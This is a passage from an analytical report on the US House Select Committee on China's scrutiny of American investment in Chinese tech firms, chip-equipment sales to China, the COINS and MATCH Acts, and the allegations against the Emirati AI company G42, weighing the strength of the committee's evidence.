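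The committee's $1.9 billion is what five firms put into selected companies over two decades, while CSET's $40.2 billion includes all investors' money in any deal that an American joined, so dividing the first by the second would not give the five firms' share. Such estimates are also rough. *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives almost the same total, $40.29 billion, for 760 deals between 2015 and 2023. That is nearly twice as many deals as CSET counted, over two more years, so at least one of the totals probably leaves out a lot of investment.

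State money was also plentiful. SMIC received billions of dollars from the Chinese government, compared with $52 million from Walden. But Walden arrived in 2001, when SMIC was new and, by Walden's account, China was short of experienced managers. Luong also described China's state investment funds as prone to corruption and waste, so a skilled private investor would be worth more than its share of the money. American help therefore probably mattered most for early companies such as SMIC and much less for those that raised money after 2015, when Chinese capital was abundant. The committee's records are consistent with this but don't prove it.

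### The firms' replies

The committee did not accuse the firms of breaking the law. GGV said it had complied with all applicable rules, sent a list of corrections and was trying to sell its stakes in three of the companies. Sequoia said it took national security seriously and had been fully separate from its former Chinese arm, now called HongShan, since the end of 2023. GSR declined to comment and Walden did not respond to reporters.

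Qualcomm told the South China Morning Post's *China tech* that its investments made up less than 2 per cent of the total. The committee's tables support this, listing about $34 million from Qualcomm Ventures, or roughly 1 per cent.

Several firms also told the committee that they had invested in a period of optimism, when Washington encouraged business with China. Gallagher accepted much of this, calling the bet on bringing China into the world economy "logical" and saying it had "just happened to have failed". The defence works well for investment in SMIC in 2001, but less well for SJSemi or for Qualcomm's $4 million investment in December 2022 in a company that ran a joint laboratory with a blacklisted university.

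### From recommendations to law

The committee recommended that Congress generally ban US investment in companies on the government's main blacklists, along with their parents and subsidiaries, and restrict investment across whole sectors of sensitive technology. The argument for sector-wide restrictions is that most of the blacklisted companies received their American money before the government listed them, so a ban based on lists would have come too late to stop those investments.

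Dominic Chiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the South China Morning Post that sector-wide limits were a "better-safe-than-sorry approach", much stricter than limits on named companies. Their drawback is that they also block investment in companies with no military ties. Luong wanted the government to define the restrictions carefully.

The Biden administration had already begun to restrict investment by sector. An executive order of August 2023, six months before the committee's report, directed the Treasury to write rules for investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The Treasury proposed them in June 2024 and issued the final version that November, according to WireScreen's *The COINS Act and the New Era of Outbound Investment Controls*. Since 2 January 2025 the rule has banned some deals and required investors to notify the Treasury of others. Investors had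 also begun to pull back on their own, and one told ABS News Service in February 2024 that "no one is touching China now."

A president can revoke an executive order, so supporters wanted a statute. Republican leaders put an outbound investment bill into a spending package in December 2024, but it was dropped. NOTUS reported that Elon Musk "helped kill the legislation". The bill would probably have affected his businesses, which gives him a possible motive, but NOTUS offered no evidence that this was his reason.

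Congress succeeded a year later, when the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence policy act. It keeps most of the Treasury's programme and extends it beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, such as very fast missiles, to the technologies covered. Ending the programme would now in effect take an act of Congress, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime*. The act also requires the Treasury to look for unreported deals and provides money for staff.

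The COINS Act does not apply until the Treasury writes regulations, which are due by 13 March 2027. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* described the January 2025 rule as still in force in the meantime. The act will expire seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it, according to Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026).

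## Chip-tool sales and G42: company figures and corporate records

Limits on outbound investment keep American money out of Chinese chipmakers, and BIS decides which American machines those chipmakers may buy. The committee had been pressing BIS since July 2023. In the House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Strengthening Export Controls* (2023), Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi sought tighter rules on AI chips and a way to stop Chinese firms from renting computing power they could not buy. In 2024 the committee pressed the bureau on chip tools and G42. The committee eventually got sales figures from the toolmakers. Its case against G42 relied on press reports, corporate links and documents that it did not release with its allegations.

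### What the machines do

Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different machines, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China. The machines coat a silicon disc, called a wafer, with thin layers of material, print circuit patterns on it, etch the patterns into the layers, and clean and inspect the result. The most advanced processors, including those for AI, have many billions of transistors, so their makers need machines that can print and etch extremely small features.

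China depends on foreign suppliers most for lithography, the printing step in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML has about 83 per cent of the lithography market. It makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the most advanced chips and has never shipped one to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China has instead bought many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The better ones can make fairly advanced, 7-nanometre-class chips, but less efficiently and with more defects. Most of the disputes since 2024 have been about DUV machines.

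### Huawei's chip network

On 16 October 2024 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to cut off chipmakers that they believed were secretly working for Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese telecoms and chip-design company. The House Select Committee on China (2024) named Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn.

The argument was mainly about ownership. In 2022 BIS had listed another chipmaker, PXW, because it might pass goods to a company already on the Entity List. An investment group owned by the Shenzhen city government controlled PXW, and the committee believed it also controlled SwaySure and Pengxinxu. Former Huawei executives ran SwaySure.

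The letter relied on outside research, citing Bloomberg, a German research institute and Chinese websites in its footnotes. As evidence of SwaySure's joint research with Huawei, the committee cited a forum post and an entry on a user-written question-and-answer site. That is poor evidence for cutting a company off from its suppliers, though BIS could check the ownership links itself.

BIS put all three companies on the Entity List that December. Moolenaar pointed out that the committee had asked for this, but the October letter had praised the department for reportedly working on the problem with allies, so BIS was probably considering action before the committee sent its letter.

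### The December 2024 rule and its loopholes

Alongside the listings, BIS issued a new rule on 2 December restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS also used the foreign direct product rule to extend its controls to many foreign-made chip tools. Under the version for chip tools, a machine made abroad can fall under US law if it contains a chip made with American technology, as almost every complex machine does. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

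Two days later Moolenaar wrote to Raimondo again, this time without Krishnamoorthi. The House Select Committee on China (2024) published his letter, which welcomed the memory controls and some of the listings but objected to several exceptions:

- BIS set different licensing policies for different factories of SMIC, the chipmaker in which Walden had invested.
- SwaySure and Pengxinxu could still get some American technology.
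- CXMT, a memory company poised to make high-bandwidth memory, was not on the Entity List.
- American companies could still supply some blacklisted factories that had a bridge or tunnel to an unlisted one.

The complaint about bridges is the most convincing. Moolenaar cited a report that SMIC had joined two factories with a "wafer bridge", and a strict rule for one factory achieves little if SMIC can move wafers or equipment to the other.

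He also wrote that the loopholes had no national security justification and suggested that industry had influenced BIS. That goes too far, because BIS had aimed its controls at advanced chips and deliberately spared older ones. The exception for SMIC's Shanghai factory, for example, covered tools for 200-millimetre wafers, while advanced factories use 300-millimetre ones. Moolenaar could reasonably want to restrict older chips too, since weapons use them, but that is a disagreement with BIS about the purpose of the controls.

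### Questions for five toolmakers

The committee began collecting its own evidence on 7 November 2024, when Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, as well as to ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Together the five have an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chip tools.

According to the House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024), the two leaders asked each company for:

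- its revenue from China since the 2022 financial year, including sales to blacklisted and state-owned companies
- its 30 largest Chinese customers
- its applications for US export licences since January 2021
- the number of each model shipped to China and the most advanced chips it could make
- details of its distributors, compliance staff, manufacturing sites and plans to move production abroad.

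DIGITIMES reported that the companies had until 1 December. Lam got an extension to 19 December and missed that deadline too. The committee's leaders called this "unacceptable" in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025). All five companies eventually cooperated, and the committee published its findings on 7 October 2025.

### What the companies sold

Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' machines and services in the 2024 financial year. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022, when Washington introduced broad controls on chip tools, and 39 per cent of the companies' worldwide sales. China accounted for up to 44 per cent of revenue at Tokyo Electron and 36 per cent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

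The House Select Committee on China also learned that five blacklisted companies were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers: SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the three firms in the Huawei letter. This gave the committee evidence from the suppliers that those three firms were important buyers, though sales records can't show whether Huawei directed them.

In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were already under US restrictions. Tokyo Electron sold these companies $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion, legally, because most US controls did not apply to the two foreign toolmakers. Since 2022 the American toolmakers' sales to the restricted companies had fallen by 56 per cent, while the foreign toolmakers' combined sales had more than tripled.

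Those sales come to about $5 billion, or 13 per cent of the $38 billion. The committee also reported that 45 per cent of four toolmakers' Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from restricted companies. That figure counts every customer under restrictions by February 2025, including those the US government restricted only after the sale.

Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all companies on the February 2025 list, which postdates those sales, rose by $2 billion. The committee suggested that Lam had shifted business to companies standing in for the blacklisted ones. The figures are consistent with that, but large orders from newly built factories that year could have produced much the same pattern. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

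Licence records showed that one toolmaker applied 196 times between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 of these applications and refused 22, and most of the others were still pending or had been returned without a decision. BIS approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and refused five. The records did not identify the machines, and the committee conceded that they were very likely not advanced.

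### Did the controls slow China down?

The figures are good evidence of how much China bought and from whom, although the committee relied on numbers from the companies, whose financial years do not match exactly. They are much weaker evidence of whether the controls worked, because rising sales could mean that the rules were too loose or that Chinese buyers were stockpiling before the rules tightened.

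Sales of individual machines come closest to showing an effect. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models to all of China, and Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero. Orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, because the rules barred it only from certain advanced factories. China bought 70 per cent of the DUV immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 per cent in 2022. The countrywide restrictions stopped sales of the models they covered, and buyers switched to the next best machine, which supports the committee's main recommendation to ban tool sales to the whole country instead of to selected companies.

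It still does not show how many fewer chips China made. Outside estimates of Huawei's output of AI chips in 2025 ranged from no more than 200,000, the US government's figure, to 800,000. Forecasters expected American companies to produce and deploy over 14 million in the United States. Part of that gap would exist without tool controls, because China started far behind and also faced limits on memory. The committee predicted that China's production of advanced chips would "grind to a halt" without the five companies' equipment. The sales figures show that China depended on this equipment, but not how quickly it would find substitutes.

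### The industry's objection

American toolmakers and their supporters argued that limits on US companies alone hand Chinese orders to foreign rivals. Two California Democrats, Lofgren and Padilla (2024), pointed out that ASML's revenue from China rose by 161 per cent between 2022 and 2023. They also described how Lam lost a world monopoly on certain machines for etching memory chips. Lam had to leave its machines behind at YMTC in late 2022, and Tokyo Electron, still working in the same factory, then developed similar technology very quickly. If they are right, the controls lost Lam a customer and helped a competitor learn to make its product.

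In their November 2024 letters, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi replied that tighter controls were compatible with a thriving industry. A year later the committee's own figures supported much of the industry's complaint, but the committee drew the opposite conclusion. It wanted Japan and the Netherlands to match American rules, and BIS to control their machines directly if the two countries refused.

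The committee also argued that the toolmakers could do without sales to China, since chip factories not built there would be built elsewhere. It quoted Peter Wennink, a former head of ASML, who expected only "a temporary hiccup". Executives have reason to reassure investors, so his remark only modestly supports a much broader ban.

A harder objection is that restrictions encourage China to replace its foreign suppliers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that they would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. The committee replies that Beijing set this goal in 2015, before the broad controls, and may already be spending as much as its toolmakers can absorb. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023. Either side could cite that increase as evidence, since the policy began before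 the controls but much of the growth coincided with them.

### The 2026 dispute over ASML

In April 2026 Moolenaar asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press the Dutch government over another ASML machine, the NXT:1965i. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) cited reports that ASML planned to begin shipping the machine to China by the end of the year. Moolenaar wanted the Dutch to treat it at least as strictly as the NXT:1980i.

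He believed ASML was reviving a discontinued model to get around the rules. The rules cover machines based partly on how precisely they align one layer of a chip with the next, so a slightly less precise machine can fall outside them and still be useful for advanced chips. The evidence about the planned shipments was thin, since it came from a financial news report of an analyst's forecast. ASML's own marketing better supported the claim that the machine was suitable for advanced chips.

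*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that in June ASML also denied a more serious suggestion from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that one of its EUV machines might be operating in China.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026 that is close to what the committee recommended in 2025. It would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chip tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill in December. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". On 5 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister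 Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, well below its share in 2024. JPMorgan estimates that the controls proposed in the MATCH Act could still cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

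### The case against G42

In G42's case, the committee feared that American technology would reach China through a friendly country, the United Arab Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chaired G42. Its main investors were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the American private-equity firm Silver Lake.

Gallagher wrote to Raimondo about G42 on 3 January 2024, and the committee released the letter on 9 January. He alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies (House Select Committee on China, 2024). He said G42 had active relationships with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genetics company whose subsidiaries BIS had blacklisted in March 2023. He feared that Huawei could get advanced hardware and cloud computing through G42, and that BGI could use G42's technology to analyse Americans'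 genetic data.

He asked BIS to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, and to explain by 2 February why it would leave any of them off. A listing could have affected Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI, which all did business with G42.

Gallagher cited a report by The Wire China that Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter, had opened a company in Beijing with Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, as its executive director. Corporate registrations can confirm or disprove this claim. Gallagher called DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42. His footnotes also cite news articles and a study by CSET. This material suggests close corporate and personal ties, but a directorship is not evidence that anyone transferred American technology.

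The broadest accusation was that Xiao operated or was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that materially supported China's military and human rights abuses. Gallagher cited only "documents reviewed by the Committee" as evidence. He did not say what they were or who had written them, so outsiders could not judge whether they supported the accusation. He also named the 13 companies without explaining what most of them had done.

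The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), claimed that a Chinese scientist linked to G42 "stole" millions of dollars' worth of US military-funded research from the University of California, Los Angeles. The letter itself did not go that far. In it, Gallagher wrote that the scientist, Song-Chun Zhu, had worked on Pentagon-funded research while taking part in a Chinese state talent programme, which may be a reason to investigate but does not establish theft.

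### G42's reply and Microsoft's investment

G42 denied the allegations. It had said in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and early in 2024 it reportedly sold its Chinese investments. The committee's letter may have added to the pressure on G42, but that pressure had already begun. Gallagher's footnotes cite a November 2023 New York Times article about American efforts to separate the company from China.

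In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also gave the US and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. The deal gave an American company more insight into G42 than blacklisting it would have, but it also gave Microsoft a financial interest in the customer it was supposed to help restrain.

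Moolenaar was not satisfied, and in July 2024 he and Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the partnership went further.

### From blacklisting to bargaining

In a letter of 2 January 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi urged Raimondo to publish a global rule that BIS had nearly ready. It would require licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights (learned numbers) of some closed AI models. The House Select Committee on China (2025) still had "serious concerns" about Microsoft's deal with G42 and the UAE's ties to China, but its leaders now called demand for American AI an opportunity to draw companies and countries away from Beijing.

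The proposal called for clear conditions. Countries with a Chinese military base would get no advanced American chips, and those hosting Huawei's cloud infrastructure would not get the weights of powerful closed models. The conditions would apply to whole countries, so G42 could cut its own ties to Huawei and still lose access because of what others in the UAE did. This would give a foreign government a reason to change only if Washington could detect violations and was willing to stop deliveries.

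The committee's leaders had also tried to give BIS explicit power over AI models through legislation. McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act on 8 May 2024 with Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat, according to the US Congress' *H.R. 8315* (2024). He argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes* that BIS could stop exports of advanced chips but lacked clear authority over AI systems, and said the bill would not affect open-source models. The bill covered systems that were dangerous to national security or that someone "could foreseeably" modify to become so, according to Baker Botts' *Bipartisan Coalition of House Lawmakers Introduces Legislation*. That test is broad for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) shows that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43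 votes to 3 on 22 May, but it did not become law.

BIS published the global chip rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. That month, the US and Emirati governments announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build. Its first 200 megawatts of computing capacity were due to open in 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are among America's most advanced AI chips. The approval carried security and reporting conditions and came less than two years after Gallagher proposed blacklisting the company. It does not prove his allegations wrong, since G42 may have won approval by changing its conduct.

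Mubadala and G42 were also the founding partners of MGX, which was set up in 2024 and has a stake in TikTok's US business. MGX is a separate company from G42, so evidence about G42's dealings with China is not necessarily evidence about MGX. But the committee has good reason to ask about MGX, because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both companies and G42 helped found it.
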